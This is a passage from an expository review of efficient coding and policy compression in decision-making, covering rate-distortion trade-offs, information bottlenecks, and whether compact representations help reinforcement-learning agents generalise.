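Montague and King-Casas also note that reinforcement-learning models assume a good representation of the possible states before learning begins. Suppose a commuter is learning which buses to board, and each bus has ten visible features with two possibilities each. Treating every combination as a separate state gives 1,024 states, and trying each one ten times would take 10,240 buses. If only the route and direction matter, there are four states, and 40 buses are enough. What the commuter learns from a red bus then also applies to a blue one. But if the states left out direction,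 the commuter would treat buses going opposite ways alike, however much experience they had. The right states also depend on the task, since someone who wants to photograph a red bus needs to know the colour. An animal therefore has to learn which states to use as well.

This changes the meaning of efficiency. Barlow's relay could drop redundancy without losing information, because the brain could reconstruct what was missing. The commuter can't reconstruct the colour of a bus from its route and direction, and ignores it only because it has no effect on the journey. Barlow warned against confusing these two kinds of coding. In the study of decisions, efficient coding usually means leaving out irrelevant information, which an agent can't do without some idea of what matters.

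Researchers have also connected efficient coding with decisions by treating reward itself as the stimulus. Some neurons that release dopamine signal *reward prediction errors*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) calculated how a population of these neurons should respond to convey the most information about the size of a reward, given a limit on their total firing. They assumed that each neuron's response rises with reward along an S-shaped curve. This theory describes how the brain represents reward, so it does not provide an alternative to reward as a goal.

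They compared the result with earlier recordings of 39 neurons in mice that received seven amounts of reward. In the efficient code, the midpoints of the curves are spread across the range of rewards, and the recorded midpoints were too. A neuron's threshold is the reward at which it fires at its spontaneous rate. Neurons with higher thresholds should have higher maximum responses, because they respond strongly to fewer rewards and so can use more impulses for each. In the recordings, threshold and maximum response had a correlation of 0.64. Neurons with higher thresholds should also have shallower curves, and they did, with a correlation of −0.55 between threshold and steepness, although the real curves were shallower overall than the theory predicts.

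In a second set of recordings, two monkeys received rewards from either a wide distribution or one more concentrated around the same average. An efficient code should be more sensitive when rewards are more concentrated, and 31 of the 40 neurons did have steeper responses in that case. This is a weaker test because Schütt and colleagues had fitted three parameters of their model to those slopes.

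They also give simple rules by which neurons could learn the code. For example, a neuron's midpoint could move up a little after each reward above it and down a little after each reward below it. If the upward step is nine times the downward step, the midpoint settles where 90% of rewards are lower. Neurons with different ratios would settle at different points and together cover the whole range. The rule closely resembles *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns the range of possible rewards instead of just their average. That theory already explained why dopamine neurons have different thresholds, but without modification it doesn't explain why their maximum responses and slopes change with the threshold.

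## How can reward be traded against the complexity of a representation?

The commuter loses nothing by ignoring the colour of a bus. An agent with little capacity may also have to drop useful information, and it then needs to lose as little reward as possible. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Shannon also founded, gives the smallest error a message can have when the sender can use only a certain number of bits, for example when a channel can't carry all of a picture of a zebra. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, economists were the first to apply the theory to action. They treated a policy as a channel from what an agent senses to what it does. The bits sent are then the policy complexity, I(S;A), and the error is the reward lost.

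### The best policy within a limit

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, set out the problem for an agent with a capacity of C bits. If Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, the policy's expected reward is

V = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where the first sum is over states and the second over actions. The agent wants the highest V it can get while keeping I(S;A) at or below C. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price, so that the agent maximises

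V − (1/β) I(S;A)

Here 1/β is the price of information, and a larger β makes information cheaper.

To find the best policy, imagine that the agent makes action a slightly more likely in state s. The extra probability brings in reward at the rate Q(s,a), and it adds to the information cost at a rate that depends on how much more likely the action is in this state than it is overall. The net benefit is

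Q(s,a) − (1/β) log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

where P(a) is the overall frequency of the action. If one action had a higher net benefit than another, the agent could improve its policy by moving some probability to it. Under the best policy, all the actions that the agent uses in a given state must therefore have the same net benefit. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s,a) + log P(a)]

with the probabilities in each state scaled to add up to 1.

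The term βQ(s,a) favours actions that earn reward in the present state, while log P(a) favours actions that the agent takes often, whatever the state. When the penalty on information is small, the first term dominates and the agent responds to each state separately. When the penalty is large, the agent mostly does what it usually does.

### A worked example

Take the red and green lights again, with 1 point for pressing the matching button. The agent presses each button half the time overall, so log P(a) is the same for both and makes no difference. The probability of a correct press is then

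e^β / (e^β + 1)

At β = 2, this is 7.39/8.39, or 88%, and the policy complexity is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for pressing correctly every time. The agent gives up 12% of the points to save slightly more than half of the information.

| β | Price of a bit, in points | Correct presses | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.69 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.35 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
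| 4 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.87 bits |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 1 bit |

(The price of a bit is 0.69/β because the formula uses natural logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.)

The *reward-complexity curve* shows the highest score a policy can achieve with a given number of bits. It rises steeply and then flattens. The first 0.47 bits raise the score by 0.38 points, and the remaining 0.53 bits raise it by only 0.12. The slope at any position on the curve equals the penalty per bit, in points, at which an agent would choose that position. An agent below the curve could earn more with the same number of bits.

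### Why common actions attract mistakes

The frequency term matters when some actions are useful more often than others. Lai and Gershman describe a task with three states and three actions, which could be three equally common pictures and three buttons. The first button is correct for two pictures, the second for the other, and the third for none.

At β = 2, the best policy presses the first button 72% of the time overall. It is right 95% of the time when the first button is correct, but only 74% of the time when the second one is, and then its only mistake is to press the first. It never presses the third button. The standard rule in reinforcement learning, called *softmax*, leaves out log P(a). At the same β, softmax is right 79% of the time for every picture and divides its mistakes equally between the two wrong buttons. The two policies use almost the same amount of information, 0.39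 and 0.38 bits, but the first earns 0.88 points per trial and softmax earns 0.79. For an agent with few bits, a bias towards its most common action is therefore part of the best policy. (Whether people show this bias is a matter for a later section.)

The formula can't be applied directly, because the policy depends on P(a) and P(a) depends on the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves this by starting with a guess at P(a), working out the policy, using the policy to recalculate P(a), and repeating. In the three-button example, if it starts by assuming that all three buttons are pressed equally often, the frequencies change to 56%, 33% and 11% after one round and to 66%, 31% and 3% after two, and they settle at 72%, 28% and 0%.

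Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* that this procedure always reaches the best policy if every action the policy needs starts with a probability above zero. An action that starts at zero stays there. The procedure also needs the reward for every action in every state. Lai and Gershman therefore give a version for an agent that is still learning, which subtracts an information cost from each reward as it arrives.

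When there is no penalty on information, the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser. At the other end of the curve it ignores the state, but it doesn't have to act at random. In the three-button task, it always presses the first button and earns 0.67 points whenever the penalty is at least one point per bit. Leibfried and Grau-Moya contrast this with penalising departures from a fixed, uniform policy, which makes an agent choose at random when the penalty is high. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) also describes the extreme case of its own trade-off as random choice. But always taking the same action uses no more bits than choosing at random, and it usually earns more.

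### How the price groups the states

Genewein and colleagues show how a penalty on information can produce categories. They imagine a shop's computer that recommends another item based on what a customer has bought. There are 13 possible purchases, such as a laptop or a bag of limes, in four categories and two broader groups. The ideal item for each purchase scores 3, the best-seller in its category scores 2.2, and the best-seller in its broader group scores 1.6.

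If all 13 purchases are equally likely, four simple rules compare as follows. The last three columns give the score after paying for information.

| What the computer recommends | Bits | Score | Net score at 0.3 per bit | At 0.5 per bit | At 0.7 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal item | 3.70 | 3 | **1.89** | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| The category's best-seller | 1.99 | 2.2 | 1.60 | **1.21** | 0.81 |
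| The broader group's best-seller | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.10 | **0.90** |
| The same item every time | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

As the penalty on complexity rises, the best rule uses larger groups. Genewein and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best policies, which can also mix recommendations. At one intermediate penalty, the computer recommended the category's best-seller for most purchases. It grouped purchases because the same recommendation suited them, without any measure of how similar the items were.

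### When a limit and a price differ

For the two lights, the agent ends up with the same policy if it is limited to 0.47 bits, if it faces a penalty of 0.35 points per bit, or if it aims for 0.88 points per trial using as few bits as it can. Lai and Gershman call such a reward target an *aspiration level*.

The three agents behave alike in this task, but they would react differently if a correct press became worth 2 points. The agent with the limit would still be right 88% of the time, because it has no more bits to use. The agent that is penalised for each bit would use 0.87 bits and be right 98% of the time, because each bit now earns twice as much. The agent with the target would stop looking at the lights, because it could meet its target by guessing, which earns 1 point per trial on average. An experimenter could therefore distinguish these agents by changing the reward, as well as by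 adding capacity.

### From actions to internal codes

Policy complexity measures how much information an agent's actions carry about the state, which may be much less than the agent has stored. In the task with eight stimuli and two buttons, the three-bit code for the exact stimulus and the one-bit code for its class produce the same button presses. Policy complexity, I(S;A), is therefore 1 bit in both cases, so penalising it gives the agent no reason to prefer the simpler code.

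The remedy is to penalise the complexity of the code itself. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) describes a policy as two steps, in which an encoder turns the state into a codeword, the internal code Z, and the agent then chooses an action based on Z. Since the actions depend on the state only through Z, they can't carry more information about the state than Z does.

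If Y is the correct button, which depends only on the stimulus, the information in the code divides into two parts:

I(S;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(S;Z|Y)

I(Y;Z) is the information about which button to press, and I(S;Z|Y) is the information that distinguishes stimuli with the same button. For the three-bit code, these are 1 bit and 2 bits respectively. The 2 bits never affect the score, so under any positive penalty on complexity it is better to drop them by merging the four stimuli in each class.

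A penalty on bits merges stimuli that have the same correct button, but it also favours confusing some stimuli that have different correct buttons. At 0.2 points per bit, a perfect one-bit code has a net score of 0.80. A code that gets the class wrong 3% of the time needs only about 0.8 bits and has a net score of 0.81.

### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory requires a measure of how bad each error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that choosing this measure amounts to choosing which features of the signal matter, and that people often don't know these in advance. Nobody can write down a correct measure of error for recorded speech, for example. Tishby and colleagues instead name a second variable and keep whatever information the signal gives about it. The code should keep the words if the second variable is a transcript,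 or the voice if it is the speaker's identity.

With S as the signal and Y as the second variable, the code should minimise

I(S;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The best code satisfies

p(z|s) ∝ p(z) exp{−β D[p(Y|s) ‖ p(Y|z)]}

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much an agent's prediction of Y would suffer if the agent knew only the codeword instead of the signal. Two signals that lead to the same prediction get the same codewords with the same probabilities, even if they look or sound nothing alike. The formula resembles the one for policies, with the loss of predictive information taking the place of lost reward.

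When the signal completely determines Y, however, the method runs into difficulties, which Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, analyse. The button task is such a case. Suppose each bit of the code costs λ bits' worth of information about the correct button. The agent then maximises

I(Y;Z) − λI(S;Z) = (1 − λ)I(Y;Z) − λI(S;Z|Y)

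If λ is between 0 and 1, the best code identifies the class perfectly and carries no other information. If λ is 1, that code ties with many others, including one that carries no information. If λ is greater than 1, a code that carries no information is best. Varying λ therefore can't single out a code of half a bit, although setting a limit of half a bit can. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that much the same happens when the signal almost determines Y.

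They also found that a code can be optimal in this sense without being interesting. One optimal half-bit code gives the class on a random half of the trials and a blank on the rest. An agent that uses it and guesses on the blanks earns 0.75 points. Another always gives a class and is right 89% of the time, which earns 0.89 points. The bottleneck ranks the two codes equally because they carry the same amount of information about the correct button.

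### What a hunter needs to see

Genewein and colleagues keep reward in the objective and add separate penalties for the information processed in perceiving and in acting. Their example is an animal that meets others of nine sizes. The three smallest are insects, which hear poorly, so sneaking up on them works well, and different insects call for different hunting methods. The three middle sizes are rodents, which are better ambushed. The three largest are cats, and the only sensible response is to run away.

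When the penalty on information was small, the best perceptual code used about 2 bits. It distinguished individual insects and separated rodents from cats, but it ignored differences among rodents and among cats. Genewein and colleagues compared this code with a sensor that reported the animal's true size with random errors. The sensor carried as many bits but led to a lower reward, because it used some of them to encode differences that didn't affect what the hunter should do.

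They then made information ten times as expensive at the stage of choosing actions, while leaving the price of perception unchanged. The hunter could no longer afford different responses to insects and rodents, so the best code stopped distinguishing them. When information was instead expensive at the stage of perception, the code mainly separated cats from everything else. What the hunter perceives thus depends on how finely it can adjust its behaviour as well as on the rewards. (Genewein and colleagues have no proof that their method finds the very best solution when there are two stages.)

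### Two ways to compress a memory

Berger and Machens (2020), in *Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity*, study what an agent should remember when its present observation isn't enough. They look for the smallest code Z that can replace the agent's complete history H of observations and actions for a given purpose. They consider two purposes, and each leads to a different code.

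A *model-based* agent hasn't settled on a policy and may want to change it. Its code has to preserve everything in the history that helps to predict future observations, including rewards. Berger and Machens call this *model compression* and minimise I(Z;H) on the condition that

I(Z′,O′; H|A) = I(Z′,O′; Z|A)

where A is the action, and O′ and Z′ are the next observation and the next code. Given the action, the present code must reveal as much about what comes next as the whole history does.

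A *habitual* agent has already found the best policy and only needs to carry it out. Its code has to predict the agent's own actions:

I(Z′,A; H|O′) = I(Z′,A; Z|O′)

Berger and Machens call this "policy compression", but they use the term differently from Lai and Gershman. The habitual agent takes exactly the same actions with a smaller memory, so it doesn't give up any reward or make its actions depend less on the state.

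In one task, a monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits three seconds, feels a second vibration and then presses a button to show which had the higher frequency. During the wait, both codes must store the first frequency. The model-based code also represents the elapsed time, which helps predict when the second vibration will come. The habitual code does not, since the monkey has nothing to do until it comes. After the second vibration, the model-based code stores only which frequency was higher, because nothing else about the vibrations affects the reward.

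The next table shows whether the codes hold the information for three new tasks, if the experimenter changes the rules without warning.

| New task | Model-based code | Habitual code |
|---|---|---|
| Press the opposite button | Yes | Yes |
| Press a button just before the second vibration is due | Yes | No |
| After both vibrations, report the first frequency | No | No |

The model-based agent is better prepared for the second task because it was already predicting the timing. Neither agent is ready for the third. Model compression prepares an agent for new rewards only when they depend on events it can already predict, so it doesn't help when a detail that used to predict nothing becomes important.

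Berger and Machens compared both codes with recordings from monkeys. The recordings didn't show the precise clock that the model-based code requires, and the habitual code, which stays steady during the wait, fitted better. In another task, mice heard a tone and had to wait for a signal before licking left or right. Even the habitual code had to track time when the delay was fixed, because the mice could prepare to lick in advance, but not when the delay was random. As predicted, the mice's neural activity changed throughout fixed delays and stayed level during random ones. However, the comparison depends on assumptions about when the animals prepare their movements, and activity during the fixed delay changed more slowly than the theory predicts.

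Berger and Machens recommend the habitual code once an agent is certain what matters, because that code is smaller. Their method assumes that the agent stores complete histories, finds the best policy, and then compresses. They acknowledge that this will often be infeasible and that real agents may have to start with a coarse code and refine it.

### Who sets the price of a bit?

The mathematics gives the best policy for any given penalty per unit of information, but it doesn't determine what the penalty should be. Tishby and colleagues state that the trade-off has no single right solution. Arumugam and colleagues treat the penalty as a hyperparameter, a number fixed outside the learning process, so for an artificial agent the designer normally chooses it. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the penalty unchanged, the penalty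 becomes one-tenth as large relative to the rewards.

An animal's environment can set the price, as it did for the spider's eyes, and one of the costs is time. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent that thinks of actions in proportion to how often it takes them, and rejects candidates until it finds one that suits the present state. On average, it has to consider at least

2^(bits)

candidates. Choosing perfectly between two equally common buttons takes two tries, and choosing between eight takes eight. If the agent could have been earning points in that time, the points it misses are the cost of the information.

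On this account, each extra bit adds more tries than the last. Going from 0 bits to 1 adds one try, while going from 2 to 3 adds four. The formulas above instead apply the same penalty to every bit. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a penalty that grows with the square of policy complexity best fit people's behaviour, which also suggests that the penalty per bit isn't constant.

The best penalty on information may also depend on how often the environment changes. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents on a series of 20 grids with hazards in different places, and gave them 100 attempts at each. They tried 51 penalties between 0 and 5, with 50 runs at each penalty. When the penalty was low, the agents' scores dropped sharply whenever the grid changed. A higher penalty made the drop smaller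 but also lowered the score that the agents eventually reached on each grid. The smaller drop doesn't show that these agents scored higher after a change, because they had been scoring lower before it. At very high penalties, the score even rose from one grid to the next, which Wu and Sims attribute partly to the agents still learning.

In tasks like these, an agent can also use fewer bits by changing where it goes. Crossing open ground takes fewer bits than following a narrow path beside a cliff, because the agent can repeat the same move instead of responding precisely at every step. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) notes that an agent with few bits will avoid risky behaviour that requires more bits, and that an agent that minimises bits will prefer places where it can easily predict what happens next. A designer who penalises the use of information more heavily may therefore get a more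 cautious agent as well as a simpler representation.

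## Do compact representations generalise better?

When an agent learns to press left for a red light and sees no other colour in training, all four possible policies for green and blue earn the same reward. Preferring compact policies, by penalising the bits of information they use about the colour, doesn't break the tie, because all four use 0 bits when the light is always red. The penalty would break the tie if the three colours were equally common, since pressing left for all of them would use 0 bits and each of the other three policies would use 0.92.

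Another kind of simplicity, the length of the written rule, does break the tie, because "always press left" takes fewer words than "press left for red and blue but right for green". The theory that connects compactness with generalisation starts from short rules like this one, and extending it to representations is somewhat difficult.

### Why short rules rarely succeed by luck

Suppose someone chooses a way of writing rules as strings of bits before seeing any data. There are at most 2ᵏ rules that are k bits long. A bad rule may happen to fit n training examples, but this becomes less likely as n grows. If there are only a few rules, probably none of them is that lucky, whereas among a huge number some will be. Adding up the chances gives a limit that holds for every rule of length k with probability at least 1 − δ:

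test error − training error ≤ √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 7 percentage points for a 10-bit rule and 59 points for a 1,000-bit rule.

The formula assumes that the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to the green light, which never came on in training.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) replaces the length of the rule with the mutual information between the training set and the rule the algorithm learns from it. If the algorithm would have learned much the same rule from a different sample, it can't have fitted details specific to this one. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes a refinement that measures this information separately for each training example, which gives tighter limits.

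These results apply to a whole learned rule. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) made the stronger claim that a neural network can generalise only if the representations in its inner layers compress the input. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), this theory implies that each bit a network removes from its representation should reduce the error on new examples as much as doubling the training data.

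However, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that a bound of this kind fails when the network learns its encoder from the same training data. For example, a network could memorise a thousand photographs of cats and dogs, and then guess whenever it sees a new one. Its code, "cat" or "dog", is only one bit, but it generalises no better than chance. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that covers such cases. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the gap is at most about

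√[(I(S;Z|Y) + I(φ;D)) / n]

The first quantity, as in the two-button task, is the information in the code that distinguishes stimuli with the same correct answer. The second is the information that the encoder φ carries about the training set D, which is large for the network that memorised its photographs. Compression also helps much less in this bound than in the earlier theory. If the encoder carries little information about the training set, reducing the first quantity from 10 bits to 9 helps about as much as adding a tenth more data, whereas in the earlier theory it helped as much as doubling the data.

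*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) extends such guarantees to agents by translating bounds from supervised learning into bounds for robots' policies in new environments. It also covers test environments drawn from a different distribution than the training ones.

### Do ordinary networks generalise by compressing?

Even a correct bound doesn't show that ordinary networks generalise because they compress. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued in 2017 that networks train in two phases, first taking in information about their inputs and then discarding what they don't need. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The phase appeared with functions that level off at both ends, but generally not with the kind most modern networks use. Saxe's team also found that networks that didn't compress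 could still generalise.

Part of the difficulty is measuring the information. In a network without noise it can be infinite, so researchers divide each unit's activity into bins or add noise, and the result depends on how they do it. The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues accounts for this, because wider bins lower the measured information but increase an error term.

*Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Pei and Hou, 2019) found the same rise and fall of information in an agent learning the Atari game Pong. An information bottleneck made both phases faster, and agents with one needed less experience to learn. However, the aim was to speed up learning, and a fall in information while an agent learns one game is not evidence about how well it would play another.

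Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 networks to classify photographs, each on one of five sets of 15,000 images, to test whether compression is connected with generalisation. Across the networks, the gap between training and test loss had a correlation of 0.71 with the superfluous information in the representation and 0.29 with the information that the whole network carried about its training set. A combination of the two had the highest correlation, 0.85. Its rank correlation, however, was 0.86, barely higher than the 0.85 for superfluous information averaged over layers. The networks also differed in architecture and training settings, so compression may have accompanied good generalisation without causing it. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that limiting this information is one way to reduce the gap, but not a necessary one.

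### Agents with a bottleneck

Experiments that impose compression on only some agents are better evidence about causes. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to maximise reward minus a penalty on I(S;Z), using a noisy encoder to limit the information. A heavy penalty at the start stops an agent from learning anything, so they began with none and raised it gradually.

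Lu and colleagues trained agents to keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 time steps by moving the cart left or right. Pole lengths ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 and pushing forces from 7 to 13 in training, then from 0.1 to 1.7 and from 1 to 40 in testing. An ordinary agent did well in training but failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, while an agent with a well-chosen bottleneck handled almost all of them. The agent with the bottleneck also scored above 195 out of 200 in six extreme settings, with poles as long as 6.8 and forces as high as 160.

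The bounds can't explain this result, because the test settings were far outside the training range. A likely reason is that a rough policy, such as moving in the direction the pole is leaning, works for poles of almost any length, whereas finer adjustments suit only the poles seen in training.

As the penalty increased, the agent succeeded in more of 20 unfamiliar settings, but beyond a certain point the number dropped sharply. Lu and colleagues found the best penalty by evaluating the agent repeatedly as they increased the penalty, and the evaluations they show include the test settings. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will face can't choose the penalty that way.

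The benefits were smaller in their other tasks. Agents trained on three mazes and then retrained on a fourth learned it about twice as fast with a tight bottleneck, but no faster with a loose one. When tested with unfamiliar body masses and joint damping, a simulated humanoid earned about 30% more reward. A simulated cheetah also did better in most tests, especially when its body was lighter than in training, though both kinds of agent got worse outside the training range.

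*Robust Predictable Control* compresses a whole sequence of observations instead of each one separately. The agent learns to predict its next code from its current code and action, and is penalised only for the bits it fails to predict. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, this agent achieved a return of 3,562. An agent with a standard bottleneck and a recurrent network, which also carries information forward in time, achieved 1,978, and agents with simpler bottlenecks achieved about 530. These results are a comparison of compression methods, and don't show whether compression helps in new conditions.

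The paper tests a simulated four-legged robot after making its body heavier or its surroundings more slippery. Compressed policies tolerated larger changes than an uncompressed one. Policies that used fewer bits were also more robust when an adversary tampered with the observations. But they often receive less reward in training, a limitation the paper calls "likely irreconcilable". In another test, an agent learned related tasks faster by reusing what it had learned from pushing an object. On the task with a wall in the way, however, an agent that started from scratch eventually did better.

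Islam, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, combined a noisy bottleneck with a *discrete* one, which allows only a fixed set of codes. They divided the representation into groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list. The set of possible codes can still be large. With 8 groups and 10 entries, for example, it contains 100 million codes.

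They added this bottleneck to an existing method and tested it on 12 control tasks. The agent first explored without any reward and then learned tasks it hadn't practised. More exploration led to better results on these tasks with the bottleneck, but could make them worse without it. But the bottleneck also changed how the agent explored, so better representations may not account for the whole difference. Islam and colleagues also report benefits when the observations contain irrelevant material, such as a television playing behind a robot arm.

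### Keeping the wrong information

In all these experiments, reward helped determine what the trained agent did. Compression becomes riskier when what the code leaves out depends only on an informational objective. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) analysed three such objectives. They call a code *sufficient* if it merges two states only when every action has the same value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. An objective is sufficient if every code that maximises it is sufficient.

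| Objective | What the code has to predict | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z′; Z,A) | The next code, from the present code and the action | Yes |
| I(Z′; Z) | The next code, from the present code alone | No |
| I(A; Z′\|Z) | The action, from the codes before and after it | No |

Here Z′ is the next code. None of these objectives penalises the code for using more bits, but each allows it to drop information that doesn't raise the objective's score. In small examples constructed for the proofs, the second and third objectives allowed the code to merge states that required different actions, and the agent then earned half the best possible return.

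Rakelly and colleagues also tested the objectives on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They learned each code from 50,000 random moves, fixed it, and then trained an agent that could see only the code. The paddle's movements don't affect the fruit, so the fruit's position doesn't help identify the agent's action. The third objective therefore produced a code that represented the fruit poorly, and the agent using it learned more slowly and never did as well. For the same reason, a self-driving car's code might leave out the colour of a traffic light. Also requiring the code to predict the immediate reward doesn't make this objective sufficient.

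In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The agent's next action determines whether the gripper will be open, so knowing whether it is open now doesn't help to predict its next position unless the action is also known. A code that maximised the second objective carried almost no information about the gripper. With that code, the agent could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

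The first objective worked in every version, but it requires the code to keep everything predictable, whether or not it ever matters, as when a fly predicts the swaying of a leaf. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no smaller code would be sufficient for every policy. If they are right, an agent can make its code more compact only by giving up some of the tasks it might have to perform.

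### Predicting reward and maximising it

An agent can use reward in more than one way to choose what its representation keeps. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares representations that support the best policy for a task with those that predict the rewards of any sequence of actions. In the simplest example, an agent moves around a nine-square grid and earns a point for entering the right-hand column. The best policy is always to go right, so the agent can treat all nine squares as one state. To predict reward, it needs three states, one for each column.

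Then the reward moves to another column, and a barrier moves too. The agent with three states can work out a new policy using the same code. The agent with one state had the smallest code that earned full reward in the first task, but it can't work out a new policy with that code, because it now needs to go left from some columns and right from others.

To test whether this holds more widely, Lehnert and colleagues tried every possible way of grouping nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, either by the reward it led to or by how well it predicted reward, and then tested the top 5% on other tasks. The groupings chosen for predicting reward did better on average in column worlds, in 100 randomly generated tasks and in small mazes.

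The column worlds and random tasks favoured compression because Lehnert and colleagues built each set around a shared three-state structure. The mazes had no such structure. Several codes with six or seven states still led to nearly optimal behaviour, but the advantage of predicting reward shrank when Lehnert and colleagues allowed only three states. An agent needs to know where it is to navigate efficiently, and keeping all nine squares separate was among the best options.

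In another experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks built from two hidden groupings and had to decide when to reuse an old code. It needed only two codes when it chose them by their predictions, but at least four or five to do equally well when it chose them by reward, because a code that suited one task often didn't suit the next. Lehnert and colleagues also trained agents on larger mazes in which the colour or brightness of the squares changed at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent with predictive codes learned to ignore these changes and applied what it had learned to a mirror image of the maze, where the best moves were different. The agent with reward-maximising codes reused a code only when exactly the same task came up again.

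Berger and Machens's model-based and habitual memories differed in a similar way. Both results suggest that an agent should keep more information than its current policy requires if its tasks will change. But the code must also suit the new tasks. Grouping squares by column, for example, would not help if the reward depended on the row.

### When the cheapest feature misleads

The one-state code also illustrates a more general objection to penalising bits. The penalty favours the feature that earns the reward in training with the fewest bits, and that feature may be misleading. For example, the CoinRun agents that learned to go right needed no information about the coin.

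Sometimes a penalty on bits favours neither of two features. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a code for the coin's position carries exactly as many bits as a code for the position of the level's end. Mutual information depends only on which situations occur and how often, so it can't distinguish two features that always coincide.

The penalty can do harm when the coin is usually, but not always, at the end of the level. Suppose it is there in 99 levels out of 100, and the agent earns a point for choosing the right destination. Always going to the end takes 0 bits and earns 0.99 points on average. Checking where the coin is takes 0.08 bits and earns 1 point. At 0.2 points per bit, checking incurs a penalty of 0.016 points and gains only 0.01, so the agent should ignore the coin. Yet with the same penalty, the agent in the two-button task still pressed the correct button about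 97% of the time. A penalty that largely preserves common distinctions can eliminate rare ones, including those that would have revealed the intended goal.

Compression helps the designer when misleading details take many bits to represent. For example, memorising what is on the television behind a robot arm takes many bits, so the compression penalty discourages it. A bottleneck can therefore remove a shortcut or encourage it, depending on whether the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. Counting bits is not enough to identify which rule the designer intended.

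### One small code for several tasks

An agent may know exactly what matters in each of its tasks but lack the capacity to represent all of it. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Cameron Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent on a line. If both of its rewards are to the right, it can collect them without any information about its state. If there is one on each side, it has to change direction, which requires 1 bit of information about its state. With less than 1 bit of capacity, the agent can get better at one half of the task only by getting worse at the other.

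They then place an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where a goal appears in one of two squares and the agent can see which. For each capacity, they calculate the code that lets the agent imitate the best policy most closely. When capacity runs short and the two goals are equally easy to reach and equally common, the agent moves towards each with probability one half. If one goal is closer, the agent specialises in it, and does so more strongly if that goal is also more common.

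An agent with very little capacity can do worse on a simple task than on a more complex one. When the goals are on opposite edges, a single bit is almost enough for perfect behaviour, but performance falls steeply below that. When the goals are in neighbouring corners, perfect behaviour takes more information, but the agent does better at very low capacity because many of the same moves serve both goals.

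Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the agent loses:

loss ≤ √D / [√2 (1 − γ)²]

D is the average divergence between the agent's policy and the best one at a given capacity, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 7.1 when the highest possible return is 10. The calculations concern ideal codes for tiny grids and don't involve learning, but they show why a compact representation can't be good for tasks in general. It works across several tasks to the extent that the same distinctions matter in all of them.

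### Simple at first, detailed later

The best level of detail also depends on how many examples the learner has seen. In the bound for short rules, length matters less as examples accumulate. For a 1,000-bit rule, the bound allows a gap of up to 59 percentage points after 1,000 examples, but no more than 2 points after a million.

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, reach a similar conclusion about neural activity. They consider stimuli that vary in a few underlying features, such as pictures of shapes with different sizes and positions. Each task divides the stimuli in two, for example into large and small shapes, and a simple readout learns the division from p examples of neural activity. Its average error on new examples is

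E = (1/π) tan⁻¹ √[π/(2p c² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1]

The four quantities that describe the neural code are:

- c, how closely the activity of single neurons follows the underlying features
- PR, the effective number of dimensions in which the activity varies
- f, how well the code represents different features in separate directions and with equal variation
- s, how well it keeps noise out of those directions

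Raising any of the four lowers the error, but c and PR matter less as p grows, while the error due to f and s remains. A code that works well early in learning can therefore work poorly later.

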